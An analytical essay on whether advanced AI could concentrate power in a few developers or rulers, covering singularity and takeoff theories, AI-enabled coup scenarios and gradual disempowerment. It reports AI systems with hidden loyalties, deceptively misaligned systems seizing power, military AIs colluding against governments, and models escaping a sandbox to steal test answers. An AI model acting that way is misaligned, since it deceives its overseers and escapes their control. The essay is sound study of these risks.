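# Whether Advanced AI Will Concentrate Power in a Few Developers, and the Singularity as a Political Event

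## What is meant by a singularity, a takeoff and a concentration of power

A concentration of power is a shift of effective control over important decisions to fewer people, regardless of the formal rules. Artificial intelligence could produce an extreme form of it, in which a very small group, perhaps the heads of one company or one government, controls humanity's future and nobody else can check them. The worry grew out of an older idea, the technological singularity, a point at which machine-driven progress becomes so fast that nobody can foresee beforehand what will follow. Both ideas rest on the premise that machines may come to do most of the intellectual work that science, industry and government now depend on.

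### The word "singularity"

The word "singularity" comes from Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a long memoir and does not mention machines, but some later writers have read self-improving machines into it. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, for instance, credits von Neumann with the idea that machines would redesign themselves until they reached superhuman ability, which does not appear in Ulam's text.

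The British mathematician Irving John Good proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would do so within the twentieth century.

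Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the modern sense of "singularity" at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described the event as the arrival of minds greater than ours by any of four routes: computers that become superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up", close coupling of people with machines, or biological improvement of the brain. He argued that our models of the world would be useless past that point. Vinge thought that von Neumann, a predecessor, still had ordinary progress in mind, and that Good had foreseen runaway growth in machine intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would be nobody's tool. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

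The inventor Ray Kurzweil uses "singularity" differently, as a metaphor for a change too radical to grasp with our present intelligence. But he expects us to improve our own minds fast enough to adapt and eventually understand it. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) restates his 2005 thesis that computing gets exponentially cheaper, engineering works at ever smaller scales, and around 2045 people will merge with AI by extending their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud.

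These views cannot all be right, at least in their bolder versions. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out that if technology follows smooth curves, as Kurzweil holds, we can predict when inventions will arrive decades ahead, but if predicting a superhuman mind takes an equal mind, as Vinge holds, we cannot reliably date anything past the threshold. The self-reinforcing intelligence explosion Good described would also bend Kurzweil's smooth curve sharply upwards once research ran at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

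The definitions also differ in who would hold power afterward. In Kurzweil's account, everyone who gets the upgrade would. In Vinge's, no human would if the singularity came through AI. Good describes a docile machine controlled by an unspecified "us", and most of the worry about concentrated power is about who that "us" would be. Some writers go further and treat the singularity itself as a political event, a change in who rules. The term is also often used loosely. When Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk spoke in 2026 as if the singularity had arrived, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus went through the rival definitions in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* and denied that any of them had been met. Even readers who think Marcus underrates current systems can accept the complaint that the executives never said which event they meant.

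### Takeoff, and the idea of a single winner

How much power the first owner of Good's machine would gain depends heavily on how long everyone else has to respond. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration in a 2014 book. *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter guide for an online reading group, lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). A coarser division into fast takeoffs of months or less and slow ones of years or decades is more useful for political purposes, because a parliament or a rival company can do much more in three years than in three weeks.

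Bostrom's model of the process fits on one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Effort grows slowly while humans supply it, because training researchers takes years. Once the system supplies most of it, effort rises with the system's intelligence. If intelligence is *I*, effort is *cI* and recalcitrance is a constant *R*, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of *R* ln 2 / *c*. If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion. The feedback loop alone therefore doesn't guarantee an explosion, and people who agree that AI will do AI research can still disagree about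 what follows.

*Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's guide, finds the case for a fast takeoff weak. It grants that idle hardware or unused content could make early gains easy, but notes that these reserves can be used only once and had probably been used up already. The case then has to rest on a huge increase in optimization power. The more recent *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes feedback loops through software, chip technology and chip production. The software loop will probably come first, and it has the shortest delays, since training a new model takes less time than building a chip factory. A single company could also run it on computers it already has.

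"Intelligence explosion" refers to a feedback mechanism, while "takeoff" refers to the speed of change. The feedback could start slowly and build over years, and a sudden jump could come from ordinary human research with little or no feedback.

Bostrom also linked the speed of a takeoff to power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination, and writes that once an AI system has one, any attempt to stop it will fail. The fear of a single winner comes from the possibility that a developer far enough ahead in a fast takeoff might gain this advantage before anyone else had started.

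The winner could then set up a "singleton", the term Bostrom (2005) had already used in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. The term is neutral and covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine. Bostrom saw attractions in a good singleton, which could end arms races. It could also prevent the danger at issue here, that a state, an elite group or an individual would use a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else or take enormous resources. But no rival state could overtake a bad singleton, nobody could emigrate from it, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

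Writers on the subject usually cite the atomic bomb as the precedent, though the comparison is weaker than it looks. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* argues that superintelligence would be a decisive advantage in the same sense as nuclear weapons, and notes that von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947, before the Soviets had the bomb. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader doubted that a few early bombs would have been enough, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. More relevant here is KatjaGrace's point that even if the United States could have dominated the world, any small group inside the country would have found it hard to do so. Von Neumann's foresight was also uneven. Ulam recalls that von Neumann thought a new calamity extremely likely almost as soon as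 the war ended, and suspects he used game theory too formally.

The United States did hold back. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom replies that many of the restraints on people with such an advantage would not apply to an artificial system. For example, people dislike risking everything they have for an even chance of doubling it. His reply works for an AI acting on its own account, but where humans give the orders, their caution still applies, however weak it may be.

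### What counts as concentrated power

Citizens ought to be troubled by a great deal that falls short of world domination. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs begin with the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance. They define it as the ability to secure outcomes one favours, including over the resistance of others. Their definition therefore also covers an actor who never meets resistance because nobody notices what it is doing or nobody can manage without its services.

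Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for an extreme concentration of power. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power. That actor or group must use it to severely disempower most people, whether politically, economically, by force or through control of what people know. The result must also become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Stead and Hobbs are concerned with harm on a global scale. An ordinary dictatorship meets the second condition within its borders but usually fails the third, because dictators die, lose allies and face pressure from foreign rivals. A company that makes a fortune from AI and spends it on luxuries meets the first condition at most.

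The careers charity 80,000 Hours uses a slightly different threshold. Its *Extreme power concentration* describes a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. No institution does that today, not even the most powerful government, so by this standard even a successful coup in a large country would be only a step towards extreme concentration.

Below these thresholds, it helps to distinguish several kinds of power: market share, wealth, influence on policy, and command of force. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The company earns a great deal of money from this, and most governments no doubt listen to it, but it has no soldiers, police or courts. It also relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, to manufacture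 its most advanced chips, and the US government decides which of the finished products may go to China.

Wealth is harder to turn into force than people tend to assume. In the KatjaGrace discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget that becomes a thousand times more productive. It would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought it much more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm could start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. The exception was a very fast jump in capability that caught everyone by surprise, which is one reason the speed of takeoff keeps coming up in the debate.

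A company can have great influence over another without any formal authority. When OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no formal control over the board, but it was OpenAI's main funder and cloud provider, and it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Altman returned, and three of the four directors behind the dismissal left the board. O'Sullivan attributes the outcome to Microsoft's leverage, though the employees' threat to leave en masse must also have mattered.

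*Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, a set of working notes, places scenarios on two further scales, one from human to AI control and the other from deliberate power-seeking to drift that nobody planned. Deliberate power-seeking is not always faster than drift. A clique of politicians could pursue a dictatorship for ten years, and public reasoning could collapse in a few months without anyone planning it.

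### How power is spread now

The world today is very unequal but still far from meeting either definition. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 800 million people get by on under $3 a day, while the three richest men together own about $1 trillion. Nearly six billion people cannot choose their government in a free and fair election. Yet over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and global income inequality is falling. No country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, and no company earns as much as 1%.

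At market exchange rates, the United States accounts for slightly more than a quarter of world GDP. The company figure is Walmart's revenue of $680 billion divided by a world GDP of $110 trillion, or about 0.6%. This greatly overstates Walmart's share, because revenue includes the cost of the goods Walmart buys to resell, while GDP counts only the value that each business adds. A company would therefore have to grow even more than the 0.6% figure suggests before it rivalled a large state.

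Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models. In late 2026 they are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Chinese companies are some months behind them, but make the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run.

*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* lists three kinds of checks on the powerful that income shares do not measure: formal checks, such as law and elections; hard checks, which exist because many people hold capital and armed force; and soft checks, such as access to information and the advantage that truth often has over lies. These checks depend on each other, because a court ruling does little to restrain someone who commands the only effective army, and voters who cannot find out what is happening will not defend the court. The fear about AI is that these checks developed among actors of roughly human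 ability and may not hold against one with vastly more.

### Whom an aligned system obeys

Good's condition was that the machine be docile. Researchers now pursue a similar goal called alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what it is meant to pursue. Even if they succeed completely, the technique does not determine whose intentions the system follows. A would-be autocrat who controlled a perfectly aligned system could rely on it to help establish and maintain an autocracy.

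Making AI reliable could also make it easier to seize power. 80,000 Hours notes that fear of misalignment deters people who might like to seize power with AI, because the AI could turn on them. Reliable systems would remove that deterrent. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, and company leaders on boards and executives, any of whom might refuse or rebel. Stead and Hobbs expect that loyal AI systems could let a leader act without them. There may also be little time to find a better arrangement. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that a fast explosion would force institutions built for a much slower pace to deal with questions such as the rights of digital beings and the division of resources in space.

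Two commenters on the *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* notes were less worried. One argued that power corrupts mostly by surrounding the powerful with flatterers who misreport the world, and that honest, aligned advisers would fix this. The other suggested that AI might create so much wealth that a few mildly altruistic owners could provide for everyone at a cost they would hardly notice. A third commenter replied that large differences in power have generally led to abuse, and asked why the poor should all end up under the altruists. The hopeful commenters may be right about how such rulers would behave, but everyone else would still depend on the rulers' goodwill and have no way to hold them to it.

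Developers could instead train AI to obey the law over any individual, which 80,000 Hours counts among the more promising remedies. This would block the crudest abuses, but it would also make it matter more who writes the law. Vinge noted the same problem in 1993, in an aside about software for running meetings, when he wrote that in a political setting such automation "would simply enforce the power of the persons making the rules".

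## The case that a small group could seize power through a lead in AI

The people who train the leading AI systems have the first say over whom those systems obey. Several writers fear that these people, or officials able to give them orders, could use that position to take over a state. The argument has five premises:

1. AI systems take over AI research and do it far faster than human researchers can.
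2. The developer that reaches this point first pulls far ahead of its rivals.
3. Its systems then outclass every defence that anyone else has, including rival AI and the armed forces.
4. Someone who commands those systems, whether an executive or an official, uses them to take power.
5. Nobody can reverse the takeover afterwards.

If all five premises hold, a handful of people, or even one person, could rule for as long as they liked. The argument is at most as likely to be right as its least likely premise. The step that most needs explaining is how a software company could become more powerful than an army.

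### Why everyone else would depend on the leader

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, argues that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as the police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. This is already true in computer security, where AI systems find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to patch them in time. Cotra expects the pattern to spread. Auditors would need AI to catch fraud that moves too fast for humans to follow, and readers might need it to filter out propaganda. If drones could hunt down anyone anywhere, the police would need drones and automated surveillance too. Eventually every army would depend on AI to hold off the other armies' AI.

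This dependence gives no single company much power while several of them sell roughly equal systems. Cotra grants that ChatGPT and Claude are now fairly interchangeable, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But she worries that a lead of a few months could matter far more once AI speeds up AI research. If research ran twenty times as fast as today, a three-month lead would equal five years of progress at the present pace. The followers would speed up too when they reached the same point, and people disagree about whether the gap would last. Cotra thinks there is a good chance that the leader would quickly build systems vastly more powerful than any competitor's. People might then have to rely on the leader's AI, such as Claude, to protect themselves from that same AI.

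The leading company could then sell its best systems or keep them. If it sold them, the police and the army would rely on the company for their defence, even against the company itself. If it had trained the systems to obey its chief executive over the ordinary chain of command, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign double agents. If the company kept the systems, it would have a vast superhuman workforce to itself, and Cotra thinks it could plausibly develop weapons that threatened the US military. This second route depends less on the government carelessly buying everything from one company without finding out whom the systems obey, but it requires the company to build many more physical things.

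In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, to fix their own software, because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) recounts in his *Essays* that by early May Britain's AI Security Institute had found an OpenAI model comparable, and that model was already on general sale. Anthropic's exclusive capability had lasted about a month. That is somewhat reassuring about the present, but Cotra's argument is about a time when a month of research counts for much more.

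One reader of Cotra's essay thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies and that the executive branch would then dictate whom the models serve. Nationalisation would change who might misuse the lead in AI, but it would not remove the lead.

### What a coup needs from other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of how someone might use such a lead. It considers company executives, heads of state and military officers. It defines an AI-enabled coup as an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters.

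More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, hardly any of them in established democracies. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how coups work. Soldiers mostly do not want to fight their own side. Each wants to end up with the winners, and guesses who will win from what the others seem to be doing. A tenth of the army can therefore beat the rest if the rest never discover that they are the majority. To keep them from finding out, plotters take the radio station and announce that the generals are with them, or call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone present has already agreed, so that nobody objects.

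The plotters also need the country to keep working afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular across society that it handed power back. Officials can also refuse orders. In 1973 the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left their posts rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Another official did carry it out, but the scandal damaged Nixon badly, and an AI system that complied at the first request would not have caused that scandal.

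AI could remove some of these needs more fully than others. A plotter with sole control of autonomous weapons would not have to recruit the first battalions. Strikes would do little to hurt a ruler whose machines could do the strikers' work. The plotter would still have to make the rest of the armed forces stand aside. Davidson thinks an automated army could make even that easier, because a tenth of its machines would be enough if they obeyed the plotter and the others defaulted to doing nothing in a constitutional crisis.

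Where soldiers are still human, plotters could use AI to shape their expectations. In one hypothetical scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and a few plotters break into it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup already has the army's support. The message serves the same purpose as the radio announcements in earlier coups, but it reaches each officer privately, from a source the officer has learned to trust.

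### Loyal workforces, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that raise the risk. All three require systems far more capable than those available when they wrote in April 2025, and two also require governments and armies to deploy AI widely.

One is the loyal workforce that Stead and Hobbs also expect, made up of AI systems that obey the head of an institution and replace the people who might refuse. Davidson and colleagues don't expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure to make government and military AI obey the law. They worry that leaders will push for AI that obeys them instead, often with a respectable argument. In their military scenario, a country rushes robot soldiers into service because of a dangerous rivalry. The head of state insists that the robots follow the commander-in-chief, as human soldiers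 do. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority.

In the United States, there is quite a good argument for letting military robots obey the president without checking whether orders are lawful. Nobody has ever expected a drone to make that check, as Davidson told AXRP, and the president is the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks an army of robots at the president's personal command would go against the intention of the Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text rules it out. The Constitution relies on soldiers who will refuse unlawful orders, and its drafters had no reason to write rules for an army without such soldiers.

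A loyal AI workforce could also help a leader seize power without using troops. Governments often have legal powers that they don't fully use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for every minor offence and leave supporters alone, while staying within the law in each case. Governments are adopting AI quickly. Schneier and Nathan Sanders report that in April 2026 the US administration disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI across the federal government, 70% more than in the last year of the previous administration. However, the count doesn't show whom these systems obey, and a tool that sorts benefit claims is very different from a battalion of robots.

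This route to power does not depend on most of the five premises. A head of state with an obedient robot army needs neither a technical lead nor strategic advice, because the strategy is obvious. Heads of state would therefore remain a danger even if no company ever pulled far ahead of the others.

The second feature is hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users while secretly serving somebody else. Davidson and colleagues consider the leaders of AI companies the most likely to plant such loyalties, since their products might end up in every important institution. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, a loyalty in one generation could carry over into the next, with few humans in a position to notice. At the time of the report, such deception was basic and easy to discover, and planting it in a prominent model would have taken a lot of technical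 work by people who might reveal it. Detection methods will also improve. Davidson and colleagues are right to leave open whether detection will keep up with concealment, but an auditor who has much weaker AI than the company under audit, or limited access to it, starts at a disadvantage.

The third feature, and the one that depends most directly on a lead, is exclusive access to the capabilities that matter for taking power: weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and breaking into computer systems. Access could narrow because one company outpaces the rest, because a government merges the companies into one project, or because a chief executive restricts the best model to a few people and cites security. Davidson and colleagues offer a calculation of what those few people would have. They take an estimate that the largest AI company will command about 10²³ computing operations per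 second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as a brain, the company can therefore run

10²³ / 10¹⁷ = 1 million to 10²³ / 10¹³ = 10 billion

copies of a human-level worker. Each copy can work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times as many as an average American, which makes the workforce equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion people. About 20 million people work full time in research and development worldwide.

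At the top of the range, one company would have 2,500 times the world's present research workforce, and at the bottom a quarter of it. Davidson and colleagues favour the upper end, partly because they think recent AI progress makes the lower estimates of the brain's computation more plausible. Even the low figure might exceed the number of people now working on weapons, who are only part of the 20 million. But these comparisons are with today's human workforce, and a group trying to seize power in 2030 would face rival companies and armed forces with AI workforces of their own. Its chances against them would depend on the size of its lead, which this calculation does not estimate.

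Exclusive access also increases the other two dangers. A president with the best strategic advice could learn how to get loyal systems into the army over Congress's objections, and an executive with the best technical help could give AI systems secret loyalties that nobody else's tools could detect. Davidson told AXRP that this would be the most obvious use of exclusive access. He thought it much less clear whether better advice could enable a coup without loyal machines.

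### An executive with a robot workforce

Davidson and colleagues describe how an invented company could seize power. Its AI systems fully automate AI development, then other mental work, then physical work. The company replaces all its own employees, invents years' worth of technology in months, brings in trillions of dollars in revenue and investment, and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. The government, worried about monopoly, tries to break the company up. The chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital and put down any opposition.

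The story's account of secrecy is more plausible than one might expect. Building a private army today takes years and needs thousands of people, any of whom could talk. The executive in the story has no human employees who could talk, and he doesn't have to hide the factories because they make ordinary robots until the final order. His motive is believable too. He turns to force because it is his last means of defending his company, not because he set out to rule anyone. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible usurpers are people who at first wanted much less power than they ended up taking.

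The story is weaker on what happens outside the capital. Davidson and colleagues note that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. But those battalions belonged to the army, so other officers could believe their commander when he claimed that the army was behind him. Nobody would believe that claim from a technology executive whose drones had just attacked the general staff, so he would have to defeat the remaining forces or frighten them into surrender. That would take a lead large enough to beat an army in the field, which the story simply assumes. It also assumes that the government does nothing until the company has trillions of dollars and a robot industry, although until then the company would depend on electricity, chips and contracts that the government could cut off.

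Davidson calls corporate coups "more speculative" than coups by heads of state because they have so little historical precedent. American companies, most famously a fruit company, have occasionally helped overthrow the governments of poor countries, but he knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried to overthrow its own. He gives two reasons. Their weapons need soldiers, whom the army trains and who believe in the law, and no single manufacturer makes all the weapons. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed all of them, there would be no other manufacturer to oppose it. The record of arms manufacturers would stop being reassuring only if both changes happened.

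If the executive wins, he could replace even his closest allies with machines and set AI systems to preserve his rule indefinitely. Davidson and colleagues note in a footnote that if the new ruler controls only one country, other countries could still prevent his regime from becoming permanent. The last of the five premises therefore holds only if the coup happens in a country with a commanding lead over the rest of the world, or if other powers agree to leave its ruler alone.

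### Whether a ruler can do without followers

Much of this case depends on the idea that AI frees a ruler from needing other people. Schneier and the political scientist Seva Gunitsky dispute that idea in *The AI Autocrat*, which Schneier says appeared in Foreign Affairs on 1 October 2026. Gunitsky's blog post *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), published the same day, explains their reasoning at more length.

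Autocrats face a trade-off between loyalty and competence. A general good enough to win wars is also popular and capable enough to stage a coup, so dictators tend to promote loyal mediocrities and then govern badly. AI seems to let a ruler avoid this trade-off, either by watching capable subordinates closely enough to keep them loyal or by replacing them with machines. Many governments find replacement appealing. The head of the Russian network RT has said that some of its presenters are artificial, need no salary and won't get arrested. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half the country's officials, and in 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates promised that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are mostly ambitions, and newsreaders are among the easiest staff to replace.

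China has tried using AI to watch its own officials. Its Zero Trust system, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies, compared more than 150 government databases to find corruption. Gunitsky thinks it probably worked too well for local governments, which began to abandon it under pressure from the bureaucrats it was watching. The original South China Morning Post report, *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019), supports only part of this. The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. The party disciplined an estimated 1.4 million people over the same period, so Zero Trust accounts for about 0.6% of the total. It covered roughly 1% of the country by area, mostly poor and remote places. These numbers are not evidence that it caught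 more officials than human inspectors would have. Several local governments did switch it off, but they gave no reasons, and the suggestion that officials were uncomfortable with it came from the system's own researchers.

Chen's report is more useful as evidence of how many people the machine needed. Officials had to hand over the data, and according to a disciplinary official in one county, none were willing until they were pressured. Inspectors spent many hours labelling suspicious patterns to train it. Others had to check its results, because it could not explain them well, and a human always made the final decision. Any of these people could obstruct it, and some did. But a determined central government can overrule a county, and China did not give up on the method. The OECD's *AI System Uncovers Corruption in Public Bidding in Zhejiang, China* (2026) describes a newer system whose alerts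 led to bribery and bid-rigging cases against officials.

Scholars of authoritarian rule disagree about how effective this kind of surveillance can be. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use it to root out officials who stall, leak or refuse orders, unless democracies build new legal protections. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, answers that surveillance doesn't guarantee enforcement, since the henchmen who act on the information can still shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a statistical difficulty as well. Any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold for raising the alarm, and if it is set low, the regime punishes loyal people and makes enemies of them, while if it is set high, the system misses real plotters.

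Gunitsky and Schneier mainly object that AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them. A ruler who automates the bureaucracy comes to depend on a much smaller group, whose work the ruler cannot judge. Gunitsky and Schneier call the engineers the "new digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that later auctioned the empire. During a revolt, an engineer could delay a warning by a few hours without anyone in the palace knowing. Russia already treats its technical staff as hard to replace. When they began to leave in 2022, the government offered them deferments from conscription and tax breaks for their firms. Countries that cannot build advanced AI depend on foreign companies instead. For example, OpenAI and Oracle will run the Emirates' big new data centre in Abu Dhabi, under American law. This is close to Cotra's picture of a government dependent on a supplier, but from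 the government's point of view.

The engineers are a real obstacle for any ruler in the near future, but this objection doesn't answer the five-premise argument, because it depends on the engineers still being needed. If AI takes over AI research, it takes over most of the engineers' work, and the executive in the hypothetical has dismissed them before he gives the order. Gunitsky writes that AI systems won't run themselves "at least for the foreseeable future", and mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that they soon would. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about the first premise and much less about politics.

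In the years before full automation, dependence on engineers is a stronger protection against a president or general seizing power than against the head of an AI company doing so. A president or general cannot tell whether the engineers are honest, but the head of an AI company may well be able to, because company heads have often been engineers themselves and will have the best systems available for checking the work. This protection also depends on the engineers' willingness to refuse, which nobody has tested in circumstances like these.

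### Whether the AI would keep the prize

A usurper who relies on AI systems instead of human followers has to trust those systems completely. If they are misaligned, the usurper may end up seizing power for them. Davidson and colleagues think a coup that relied on deceptively misaligned systems, which only appeared obedient, might well succeed for a while, until the systems took power themselves. Cotra describes a similar scenario in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese armies are both badly misaligned and might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their own goals differed.

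The robots' unreliability would deter a coup only if the people planning it knew about the fault. Davidson told AXRP that a president who knew the robots were unreliable would be foolish to give them an army. But if the president wrongly believed they were loyal, he or she would go ahead, and the coup would succeed just as if they were loyal.

In July 2026 OpenAI turned off the safety filters on two models for a hacking test and shut them in an environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Schneier and Barath Raghavan class this with other cases in which an AI system completed its task in a way that its controllers never intended. Such visible failures should make people wary of staking their own survival on an AI system. But the people most likely to do so are those most confident that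 they have the problem under control and those who are about to lose everything anyway, such as an executive whose company the government is breaking up.

The objection is also little comfort to everyone else, who would lose control of their government whether or not the AI obeyed the plotters. Better alignment would leave the plotters in charge instead of the AI, and Davidson thinks it would remove the fear that deters them mainly if people widely knew that the problem had been solved. Until then, plotters have to guess whether their AI will obey them, and a wrong guess could lead them either to hold back when it would have obeyed or to seize a country and lose it to the AI.

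## The case that power could concentrate without anyone seizing it

Power could also pass to a few people without anyone plotting to rule, if firms and governments keep replacing people with cheaper machines for the same reasons they buy any other equipment. Ordinary people hold power today largely because states and employers need them to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers. If machines take over all of that, people lose their means of applying pressure, and whoever owns or commands the machines can ignore them.

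### The bargain behind popular government

Dean Ball (2026) gives the most general form of the argument in the September essay that launched OpenAI's AI Futures blog. He had joined the company about six weeks earlier, but he presents the essay as his own view and not OpenAI's. Ball describes the modern state as the product of long bargaining between owners of capital, holders of political power and everyone else. Governments have always relied mainly on willing soldiers, police and officials for their monopoly on force, and on willing taxpayers for their money. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, revenue from data centres could replace revenue from wages, and software could run much of the bureaucracy. Governments would then have little reason to bargain with the public.

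Ball takes the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, who doubted that written limits on power would hold against people determined to exceed them. Ball extends this doubt to elections and thinks people can keep voting for their representatives while losing control over what happens to them.

The historical part of the argument has decent support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive as they came to rely on their citizens for money and military service. A state that needed skilled workers and motivated conscripts had reason to build schools and extend political rights. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025), adds that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up some of their wealth and power partly because they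 feared riots and strikes that would have stopped their factories.

This history explains why rulers shared power, but not whether they could take it back once the original reason had gone. Some writers assume they could. In *You Will Eat The Bugs*, Woodhouse follows the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought modern societies treat individual rights as almost sacred because a complex division of labour makes everyone depend on everyone else. Woodhouse's conclusion that democracy is impossible where labour is cheap is too strong, since India has held competitive elections for most of its history as an independent country, with some of the cheapest labour in the world. Institutions and beliefs evidently matter in their own right. The dispute is about how much they matter, and how long they would last without the economic need that helped create them.

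### AI revenue and oil revenue

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) draw on the example of countries whose governments already get their revenue from something other than their citizens' work. They think powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power. A government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax. A technology company gives its engineers free meals because rivals would otherwise hire them. AI that does the work more cheaply removes the first reason and, if it also runs the police and the army, much of the second.

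Governments would then resemble rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil. Many such states suffer from a "resource curse", in which the country earns a great deal but most of its people stay poor. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine expect the share to climb as AI companies grow, and suggest that the curse will be taking hold when state budgets look more like Norway's, where oil supplies about 30%, or Saudi Arabia's, where it supplies 75%. They expect AI to be worse than oil for two reasons. Oil runs out, so a sensible oil state prepares its people for other work, and even the worst oil state needs people to run the wells and guard the palace. They also argue that customers' preference for humans may not keep jobs safe. A government that gains nothing from educated workers has no financial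 reason to pay for schools, even if parents prefer human teachers.

The evidence for a "resource curse" is mixed. Drago and Laine's first example, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is a poor test of how governments behave when they collect large resource rents. The country has an estimated $24 trillion of minerals in the ground, and nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But those minerals are untapped and bring the government no income, and the country has been through decades of war.

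Their comparison of Oman with Equatorial Guinea is much better. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose work Drago and Laine use, argue that credible threats of revolt frightened rulers like Oman's into building welfare states. Omanis therefore did well without being needed as taxpayers, but they had leverage because they could revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler with automated surveillance and cheap drones would have no revolt to fear.

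Norway is a counterexample to the comparison. It has saved its oil income in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per inhabitant, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had stable elections, honest officials and working courts before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but that those that were already fairly democratic did not, which is encouraging for today's democracies.

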